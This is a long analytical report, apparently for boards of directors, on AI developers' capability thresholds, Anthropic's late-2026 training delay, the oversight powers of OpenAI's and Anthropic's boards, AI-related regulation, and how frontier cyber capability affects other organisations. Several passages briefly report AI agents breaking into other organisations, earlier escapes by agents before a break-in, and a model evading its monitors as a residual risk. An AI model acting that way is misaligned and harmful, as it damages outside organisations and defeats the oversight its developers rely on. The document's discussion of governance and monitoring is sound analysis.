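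Anthropic calls the first plan "eyes on everything". According to Zinner, Anthropic warned investors that it could lose sight of some processes as Claude speeds up the company's work, and that people would then struggle to understand or control them. Keeping a full record of development work is a sensible response to that risk, whether the true speed-up is 1.8 or 2.2.

For the fourth plan, Anthropic built an automated system that searches for ways past its biological weapons filters, and compared the system's findings with those of paid outsiders between April and September. The test covered only these filters, so it is limited evidence about the company's other safeguards.

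Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay are harder to apply. Both concern models past the AI research threshold, but Anthropic had declared that its research programme was past the threshold, without saying that any model was. On a literal reading, the determination may not have activated either promise. The first would probably not have required a delay anyway, because it applies only when Anthropic has a significant lead, and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

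### The delay announced on 30 November

Twenty days after the second amendment, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was slowing down. According to Mathur, the company had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The restricted clusters were meant to make it harder for thieves to copy model weights and research secrets. Anthropic was also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own.

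If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as it used to, a six-week delay postpones as much progress as it used to make in twelve weeks. But the company did not stop all its research, so it will probably recover some of the lost time.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. A release pause would affect customers sooner than a training delay. It would also be a quick reversal, since Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier. These were its first frontier models since Amodei called for a slowdown in September, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*.

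Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of its successors. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security work once it has passed internal checks. The wait addresses the danger behind the AI research threshold, which is that each model speeds up work on the next. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's three internal models finished training only about six weeks apart, so a two-week wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for about a third of that interval, whereas a 60-day wait would keep it out until after the next had arrived.

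#### Whether the threshold caused the delay

Amodei said that no safety or security incident, and no credible worry about one, had prompted the delay. He described it as a proactive step to meet a higher standard. His account rules out an explanation like the one OpenAI gave for its September pause, but it doesn't establish that the 10 November determination caused the delay.

The delay may be connected to the determination, since it came soon afterward and several of the measures match the policy's plans for the threshold. Anthropic's attitude to acting alone may also have changed. In late October, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later Anthropic was slowing down by itself.

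On the other hand, Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September. His first reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. On 5 November, before the determination, McCandlish had promised new safety and security steps. The company completed its share sale between the two announcements. The simplest explanation is that the same evidence of rapid progress led to both the determination and the delay, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. The delay therefore doesn't prove to a director that crossing the threshold changes what Anthropic does.

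The end of the delay also depends on Anthropic's judgement, since the company will extend it in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. After an earlier pause at Anthropic, which followed incidents with its agents, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Without a published standard for "satisfied", the November delay isn't predictable or verifiable either.

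### Should Anthropic have waited?

Declaring early makes sense because evidence about pace arrives late. A rise in benchmark scores appears only after a model has finished training, months after the research that produced the rise. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had recognized one earlier acceleration only afterwards. If it waited for a full year of doubled progress, it would go without its extra precautions during a year when it most needed them.

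A doubled pace also leaves less time to prepare. In the six months it takes to build some controls, AI would advance as much as it used to in a year. The planned measures are fairly cheap and reversible, so a roughly 40 per cent chance that the pace had already doubled would be more than enough to justify keeping better records.

The objection is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but the redactions prevented it from passing them on. Later events can't prove a forecast wrong if it gives no figure or date, whereas repeating a test can expose a wrong result.

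Relying on a forecast also gives Anthropic a lot of freedom over timing. In August, the policy already allowed the company to count an expected doubling. Its private estimate was close to 2, and it thought the true figure might be higher, but it didn't declare the threshold met. Anthropic may have had good reasons, because most of the researchers leaned the other way and it trained more models in the following months. But outsiders can't tell whether the evidence changed or the company became more willing to declare the threshold met.

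Anthropic's incentives don't settle the matter either. Companies have a reason to mention risks early, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Investors may also like to hear that progress is speeding up, and thezvi reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI central to the business plan. But if Anthropic had wanted to advertise its speed, it would probably have made a separate announcement instead of only including a passage among the risk warnings.

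Two earlier forecasts of the pace were too low. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. These misses suggest that waiting for certainty would be riskier than acting on Anthropic's forecast, though they don't show that the forecast is right.

Anthropic was therefore right to declare early, but it should have published a forecast that could be proved wrong. It could state the baseline, the pace it expects, the date by which it expects to reach that pace, and the result that would lead it to withdraw the determination. This would reveal little about its methods. Anthropic already let METR publish an estimate of its past pace, and one number for the expected pace would probably not help rivals much more.

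McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. In the Mythos 5.2 card, the company also promised to say more about overall trends soon. On 12 November the latest entry on its policy page was still the August risk report. The policy schedules risk reports every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. Anthropic will have to decide whether to resume training before then.

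## What boards of AI developers decide

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives decide what to do after a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI's board safety committee can halt a release, while Anthropic's board usually hears about a decision after management has made it.

### From recommendation to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI explicitly says that leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so the group can record an objection but can't delay a launch. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

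The Safety and Security Committee and the full board are above management. Under the April 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

The committee's power has since grown. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured into a company overseen by a non-profit foundation, after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, reports that these agreements let the committee require safety measures, including halting a model's release. OpenAI had earlier said that the committee and the full board could together delay releases.

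It is less clear whether the committee can stop training. The agreements give it oversight of development as well as release, and a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which actions need approval. This matters most at the Critical level, where safeguards are required during development. If the approval right covers only releases, the committee could approve or reject Astra's release on 3 September 2026 but not the restart of OpenAI's largest training run six days earlier.

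The agreements also require the company's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. They may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On a plain reading, a director can't oppose a delay because it would reduce revenue. But a director could still argue that the mission needs the money, so the rule may be hard to enforce.

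The committee's independence depends heavily on its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. He is the only foundation director who does not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director by late October 2026, and OpenAI had not named one by September.

### Executives, board and Trust at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff draft a risk report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then approve the report and decide on any resulting plans for training or release. The board receives their decision only afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects a majority of the directors. The two officers must include the internal criticism, so directors can at least see where staff disagreed.

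The important exception is that Anthropic requires both the board and the Trust to approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway. This check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive. However, the executives approve the report's reasoning, so they have a lot of influence over whether it relies on the argument. A report that finds the overall risk low doesn't need the directors' approval.

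The board must also approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust, so the July 2026 rewording that narrowed the AI research threshold needed its approval. This may be the board's most important power over threshold crossings, since it lets the directors decide where the threshold lies.

According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can replace the directors it elects, who form a majority of the board. The company can release a model before the Trust has time to replace them.

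The Trust's control may also be weaker than it looks. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them.

Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. They can therefore consider lost revenue when making safety decisions, although the company has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

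The table sets out who can do what.

| Body | Informed | Advises | Approves | Can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | Receives test and safeguard reports | Recommends safeguards and whether to release | Threat models | No |
| OpenAI chief executive or delegate | Receives the group's recommendations | – | Final decisions and residual risk | Yes |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Can demand reports | Can ask for changes or more evidence | Safety and security actions, under an unpublished contract | Can halt a release; unclear for training |
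| OpenAI board | Can review decisions through the committee | – | – | Can reverse management's decisions |
| Anthropic chief executive and scaling officer | Receive the draft report and criticism | Propose policy changes | Risk reports and resulting plans | Yes |
| Anthropic board | After the decision | Consulted on outside reviewers | Policy changes; reports that rely heavily on rivals' risk | By refusing to approve such a report |
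| Anthropic Trust | After the decision, and in regular briefings | Consulted on policy changes | Outside reviewers; reports that rely heavily on rivals' risk | By refusing to approve such a report |

Anthropic's board can presumably also overrule or dismiss its executives, as company boards ordinarily can. But a director who wanted to stop a release that way would have to start a confrontation, whereas OpenAI's committee can use a power that everyone has already accepted.

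### What directors are known to have done

The best evidence of a board using its powers comes from a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company hadn't pushed back.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether either request followed a model crossing a capability threshold. Both came before the company's doubts about Astra, and neither Kolter's reasons nor the models' names are public. The requests may have concerned other risks, since Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues". Fortune (2025), which carried the interview, gives the example of a chatbot that harms people's mental health.

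According to the public record on Astra, OpenAI's executives tightened the controls, paused training and released the model. The company briefed the committee on its research restrictions and said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, but it has not published any decision by the committee on the restart or the release. Accounts of the November determination and the training delay at Anthropic also describe decisions by the company and Amodei, and no separate vote by the board or the Trust.

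The directors may well have done more in private, as board discussions are normally confidential. But outsiders can't tell whether the committee questioned Astra's release closely or just listened to a briefing. OpenAI has to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain calls for the first one to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority. The company could do this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

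### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into or access systems in unintended ways.
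2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The most useful link in this oversight structure is between outside auditors and the board, because directors who get reports from the auditors don't have to rely entirely on management's account of whether the controls work.

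Google DeepMind's framework already committed it to a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and Meta's committed it to stopping development in some circumstances. In the accord, the chief executives of Google and Meta also agreed that an independent board committee should follow up on problems. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Business Standard, the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single way to test models, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Two companies could therefore claim to comply after audits of very different quality. The committee's job is to see that problems get fixed, which is weaker than a right to stop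 a release.

### What the law adds

In the European Union, the law applies to OpenAI through its Irish subsidiary, which is legally the provider of its most capable models there. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian rules, makes the subsidiary's directors responsible for overseeing systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from such models. The directors and the Safety and Security Committee also see important changes to the framework. It is hard to know how much influence these directors have over a model that another part of the company builds.

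Crossing a capability threshold can create new duties under these rules. If further training or a serious incident undermines the reasons for considering a model's risk acceptable, OpenAI must reassess the risk and update its report on the model as appropriate. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and reviews the whole framework at least once a year. If the annual review finds that OpenAI hasn't followed the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI must draw up and carry out a plan to fix this.

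Under California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. At OpenAI, the duty to comply falls on the operating company, not on named directors.

OpenAI's compliance framework also leaves out some of the company's voluntary promises. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework lacks the rule that OpenAI will halt development at the Critical threshold. The framework also weakens the commitment to outside testing, since OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts. On this reading, the board could let development continue past Critical without violating the framework that California enforces.

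New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The strongest legal constraints on a developer's board seem to come from OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general. The agreements give a named committee the power to halt a release, require regular meetings with the attorneys general's offices and allow the state to hire experts at the foundation's expense. But they exist because OpenAI began as a non-profit, so they don't bind its rivals.

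### A board paper on a suspected crossing

Directors can use their powers well only if management gives them the right information. Suppose a developer's testers suspect that a model still in training has crossed the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. The board could make a first decision from a two-page paper. The table lists the paper's main contents, using invented figures throughout.

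| Part of the paper | What it tells directors |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model may be able to break into well-defended software without human help. Management puts the chance at 47 per cent |
| Test result | The model broke into 3 of 12 products, which meets the success rate of one in four that the company had set as a warning level |
| Sampling error | With only 12 products, the true success rate could be anywhere from 5 to 57 per cent |
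| Test error | The test catches about 80 per cent of models that have the ability and wrongly flags about 10 per cent of those that don't |
| Dissent | The head of security puts the chance at 73 per cent, and the head of testing at 23 per cent |
| Recommendation | Tighten security for eight weeks and test again |

The paper should show how management arrived at 47 per cent. Before the test, management thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model had the ability. Of 1,000 such models, the test would flag 170, and 80 of those, or 47 per cent, would have the ability.

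The two dissenters dispute different parts of this calculation. The head of security thinks the starting estimate should have been 25 per cent, because the previous model was already close to the threshold. The head of testing accepts the 10 per cent estimate but suspects the test wrongly flags 30 per cent of models, because some of the products had weaker defences than planned. Directors can ask for evidence on both points without being able to write an attack.

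The second page compares the options. Management estimates that if the model has crossed the threshold and nothing changes, the expected harm over the eight weeks, including harm to the public, is $1 billion. The last three columns show, in millions of dollars, each option's cost plus the harm it would fail to prevent.

| Option | Cost | Harm prevented | Total at 23% | Total at 47% | Total at 73% |
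|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep current controls | $0 | None | 230 | 470 | 730 |
| Tighten security | $30 million | 50% | 145 | 265 | 395 |
| Tighten security and pause training | $250 million | 80% | 296 | 344 | 396 |

Tightening security has the lowest total in all three columns, so the board can act without deciding which expert is right. If the figure for security is at the top of its range, though, a pause would be almost as good.

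The estimate of harm matters more than the dispute between the experts. If the estimate were $2 billion instead of $1 billion, the total at management's figure of 47 per cent would be $500 million with tighter security alone and $438 million with a pause as well. The directors should therefore spend much of the meeting asking where the $1 billion estimate came from.

The paper must also state the residual risk. At 47 per cent, tighter security would still leave $235 million of expected harm. The safeguards reports that OpenAI prepares for its advisory group are a good model. They set out the controls against each route to severe harm, how well those controls work, what risk remains and any limits to the information. Here the main remaining routes might be an employee who misuses authorised access and a model that evades its monitors.

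The board must then decide whether to accept that risk. If it had already set a limit of $200 million for any eight-week period, tighter security alone would be unacceptable, even though it has the lowest expected total. A pause would reduce the remaining harm to $94 million.

Finally, the paper sets a date for review and a rule for removing the controls. Tighter security is worth its cost while the chance of a crossing is above 6 per cent ($30 million ÷ $500 million). If the model fails a new test on fresh products, the chance falls from 47 to about 16 per cent, so the controls should stay. A second, independent failure would lower it to about 4 per cent, which is low enough to remove them. If management hasn't finished the new test after eight weeks, the controls should continue and management should explain the delay to the board.

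### Whether directors can judge the evidence

A sceptic could say that a paper like this only appears to give directors control. Few directors could tell whether a test really has a 10 per cent error rate, and management chooses which facts to include.

Boards' lack of expertise is the smaller problem. A machine-learning professor chairs OpenAI's committee, which has included Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Anthropic's two committee members have less obvious technical backgrounds, and thezvi describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. But much of a board's decision concerns how much harm to tolerate and how much money to spend preventing it, and technical experts have no special authority on either. Directors can hire advisers for the technical questions.

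The board's dependence on management for information is harder to fix, because even an expert director can miss what a board paper leaves out. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of what on-call staff already knew, so the committee could hardly have learned it from them. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes.

The committee also seems to have few resources. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone specifically to help it oversee the company, although the foundation has hired staff to give out grants. OpenAI may provide support that it hasn't disclosed. But a committee without its own staff would struggle to check test records from 1,200 agents, or even to know to ask for them.

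Outside reviewers can give directors a second source of facts. Anthropic sensibly requires that its reviewers have no financial interest in the company and that their income and reputation not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. They also see nearly all of each risk report, because Anthropic may redact their copy only to meet legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights.

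Outside reviews can arrive soon enough to correct a long-term plan but far too late to affect a release. The board sees a report only after management has made its decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment, so their opinion could reach directors 37 days after the report does. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. It requires a review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

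Directors should also check what an audit covers. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. A company could pass such a review even if it made a bad decision, as long as it followed the procedures.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for an extended period, could solve the timing problem because they see evidence as it arrives. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as accepting such evaluators. METR used evidence from unreleased models to estimate Anthropic's pace, an example of what this kind of access can produce. Commercial secrecy may justify redacting such evidence for the public, but it does not justify withholding it from the company's directors.

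Evaluators who spend months inside a company may become reluctant to criticise it, particularly if it can dismiss them. Having them report to the board committee would help, as would requiring the committee's consent before management can dismiss them. Evaluators still couldn't replace directors, because they can estimate a risk but have no authority to accept it on the company's behalf.

Outside testers may also be denied access to a model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The government replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested Astra the previous week, before its public release, but did not say whether Anthropic had refused access to the model. If the report is right, a developer that had supported outside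 scrutiny could still withhold a particular release from one of the world's leading testers.

A board could take that choice away from management by resolving that no model past a threshold goes on sale until an outside body has tested it and reported to the directors. OpenAI's committee can probably already impose such a condition, since it can require safety measures before a release. At Anthropic, the Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, but this doesn't give it the right to have outsiders test a model before customers get it.

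## What a crossing means for the boards of other organisations

A bank, hospital, factory or government department doesn't build frontier models, but criminals may attack it with one, and its own staff may use one at work. When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, a hospital's directors learned something about the model but nothing about their own hospital.

### Why a crossing is indirect evidence

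A developer's announcement of a crossing covers only the model's ability. Before the model can harm another organisation from outside, attackers still have to get hold of it, decide to use it and find a way into the organisation's systems.

| What has to be true | How much a crossing reveals | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model has the ability | A good deal | Independent tests |
| Attackers can get the model | Little | Release terms, reports of illegal resale, tests of freely available models |
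| Attackers use it | Nothing | Incident reports from national cyber agencies, the organisation's own logs |
| The attack would work here | Nothing | Scans of the organisation's systems, recovery exercises |

A model's capability can be a poor guide to how freely people can use it. In December 2026, AISI published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers get one with stricter safeguards. A free model that nobody has declared to have crossed any threshold may be a bigger danger to a badly defended company, because anyone can run it without filters. Directors can do the most about the last row of the table, and they can find the answer without a developer's help.

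A crossing is more direct evidence for an organisation that uses the model, because the model works with the organisation's own passwords and permissions. The board should ask which systems its AI agents can reach and who can stop them. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that relying on a human to approve every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Staff may also use unapproved tools, a risk that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) raised in its annual review, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

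### What officials asked boards to do

The British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote to business leaders on 15 April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos. In their letter, *AI cyber threats*, they said AISI had found the model substantially better at attacking computer systems than any it had assessed before. They also said frontier capabilities were doubling every four months.

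More warnings followed from regulators, the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the NCSC.

| Date in 2026 | From | Main requests | What went beyond ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | UK ministers | Discuss cyber risk at the next board meeting, get certified in the basics, join a free alert service | Nothing |
| May | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Treasury | Make sure boards understand frontier AI; fix flaws faster, including those in suppliers' software | Consider AI-enabled defences |
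| June | Five Eyes cyber agencies | Assess risk and readiness, put the basics first, give security leaders authority and money, stay engaged | Use AI deliberately for defence |
| November | Bank of England | Prepare for a stress test in 2027 | Threats from frontier AI included in the test |
| 1 December | NCSC | Disconnect what needn't be online, watch for intruders, be able to isolate and recover systems | Deal with flaws within hours |

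Almost all of this was ordinary security practice, and the officials said so. Kendall and Jarvis described their steps as "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats". The certificate they recommended, Cyber Essentials, covers simple protections against common attacks. *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* states in a footnote that it isn't meant to introduce new expectations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh acknowledged in December that none of his advice was new, though he thought the urgency was.

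Familiar advice can deserve more attention after a crossing. Under the expected-loss rule, a measure that wasn't quite worth its cost last year becomes worthwhile if attacks get cheaper and more frequent. But a board that had already done the basics had much less to do in April than one that hadn't, so the letter was a better reason to check that the basics were in place than to buy anything.

The Five Eyes agencies wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that the timeline "is not years, it is months". Professional Security reported a complaint from Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point that such warnings do little to offer guidance. He had a point about the agencies' four requests to leaders, which were very general, but the agencies also told businesses to deal with old systems, rehearse their response plans and assume that some break-ins will succeed. The most useful request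 was that leaders should be confident their controls will work during a real incident. A list of controls can't give a board that confidence, so it needs to see the results of an exercise.

Some regulators also planned to check on organisations' progress. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, told operators of essential services that it expected them to follow NCSC advice and would be in touch "to take stock of progress so far" (Black, *Ofcom letter to operators of an essential service*).

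The Bank of England's warnings grew stronger over the year. In July it said it was unclear whether better AI would favour attackers or defenders. In August its governor, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that financial firms should be ready to rebuild critical systems and data from scratch. The Insider's *Глава Банка Англии призвал финансовые организации готовиться к ИИ-атакам* reports that he was particularly worried about banks, exchanges and payment systems that depend on the same technology suppliers, since one attack on a supplier could disrupt many of them at once. In September the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said the summer's break-ins by AI agents reinforced its call to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*.

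Then in November the Bank announced that its 2027 test of how financial institutions cope with cyber incidents would include threats from advanced AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the authorities will also rehearse how they would coordinate during several incidents at once. The test is a stronger measure than any of the letters, which a director can read without acting on, because it will show whether the firm can keep working.

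### The letter from the companies

On 27 August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a letter on cyber defence. According to Constantin (2026), they asked businesses and governments to make it an immediate priority for their leaders, and companies to fix the weaknesses in their own software. They also asked governments to coordinate with one another and with industry, and leading AI companies to give access, money and training to the people who defend critical infrastructure.

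The best-known signatories had a good deal to gain from the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that defenders can use against attacks by other models, and Google and Microsoft sell security products. The letter came weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations, and a call for everyone to improve their defences moves some attention away from what developers should do to restrain their models. Even the promised help for infrastructure, which would cost the companies something at first, could win them long-term customers.

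Much of what the signatories wanted was about to become law anyway. Constantin points out that, from 11 September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require vulnerabilities to be reported within 24 hours. The letter's advice was sound, but a board could ignore the letter and lose very little, because officials with no model to sell had been asking for the same things since April.

### What is known about actual attacks

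On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* specifies that these were attacks reported to the NCSC. Neither that article nor The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* gives the number of attacks or defines "AI-assisted". 10 Downing Street's account of his evidence, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, omits the comparison.

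If the claim is right, November had more than six times as many reports as an average month from May to October. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because even with only six reports in the earlier period and seven in November, a split that uneven would happen by luck about once in 1,000 times. A change in reporting is more plausible. The NCSC published a warning about AI-assisted attacks on 24 November, and victims who read it may have recognised or reported attacks they would otherwise have described differently. The phrase is also undefined, so it could cover both an email that a criminal drafted with a chatbot and a break-in that a model carried out almost alone.

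The NCSC's warning comes closest to a definition. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen the rise since September and linked it to "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, of which ARTEX is the best known, connect an AI model to hacking tools so that the model can plan an attack, look at the results and try again. Developers originally made them for authorised security testing.

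The same warning is also the best evidence against a direct link between crossings and attacks. According to the NCSC, attackers were combining the frameworks with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. They exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. They were getting in through default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. A company that kept a default password in 2026 was therefore in more danger than before, even though attackers didn't need a Critical model to break in.

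Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the security company Infrawatch found 8,105 computers running such frameworks, though some of those computers must belong to legitimate testers.

The attack that prompted Burnham's remarks hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which announced disruption to online services on 27 November. Many were still unavailable on the fifth day. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools were used. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this is not a completed forensic finding and that the government has not named the tools.

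Figures for earlier months are less alarming. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The year before, it handled 429 incidents and classed 204 as nationally significant, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*. If the NCSC used the same categories in both years, the most serious attacks fell by about 60 per cent in the year that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol appeared. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, likewise found that incidents in the first seven months of 2026 were in line with expected trends.

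The jump in capability in April didn't produce a visible wave of attacks by the end of the summer, and reports began to climb only in the autumn. That would fit a delay between a model gaining an ability and criminals using it, though a few months of figures can't establish one. Attackers still get in by much the same methods. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote service. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, says there could be an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, not because AI has led to new kinds of attack.

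### How soon open models might catch up

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. The date when open models match a restricted model is therefore a rough guide to when that model's abilities will become available to everyone.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag between closed and open models by testing both on the same tasks and comparing the release dates of those that perform alike. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On the simulated company network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier in November 2025. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to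 ten months.

Open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. Adding four to seven months gives a date between early January and early April 2027. With the longer lag from 2025, the range would be early March to early July.

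These dates are too uncertain to treat as a forecast. The estimate comes from two open models, and AISI says it doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Astra was another large jump. If the lag had held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both April models, between August and November. The best candidate in a later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart was Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2. But it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This result suggests that the lag can lengthen after a jump, although a gap in scores can't be converted directly into months, and the leading models may have been newer than Mythos Preview.

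The lag could also be longer on networks with active defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the best from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The danger may also begin before the lag ends. Some attackers already buy access from illegal resellers, and states may develop their own models. A commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, notes that China's 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress with its own system for finding software flaws. The commentary argues that Mythos belongs to a class of capabilities that is likely to spread, so containing one model would not be enough.

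Boards can best use January to April as a planning date. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws first. The NCSC has begun to do this for the government. Its pilot of Project DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to search official code, found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK.

### A board with a 30-day patching cycle

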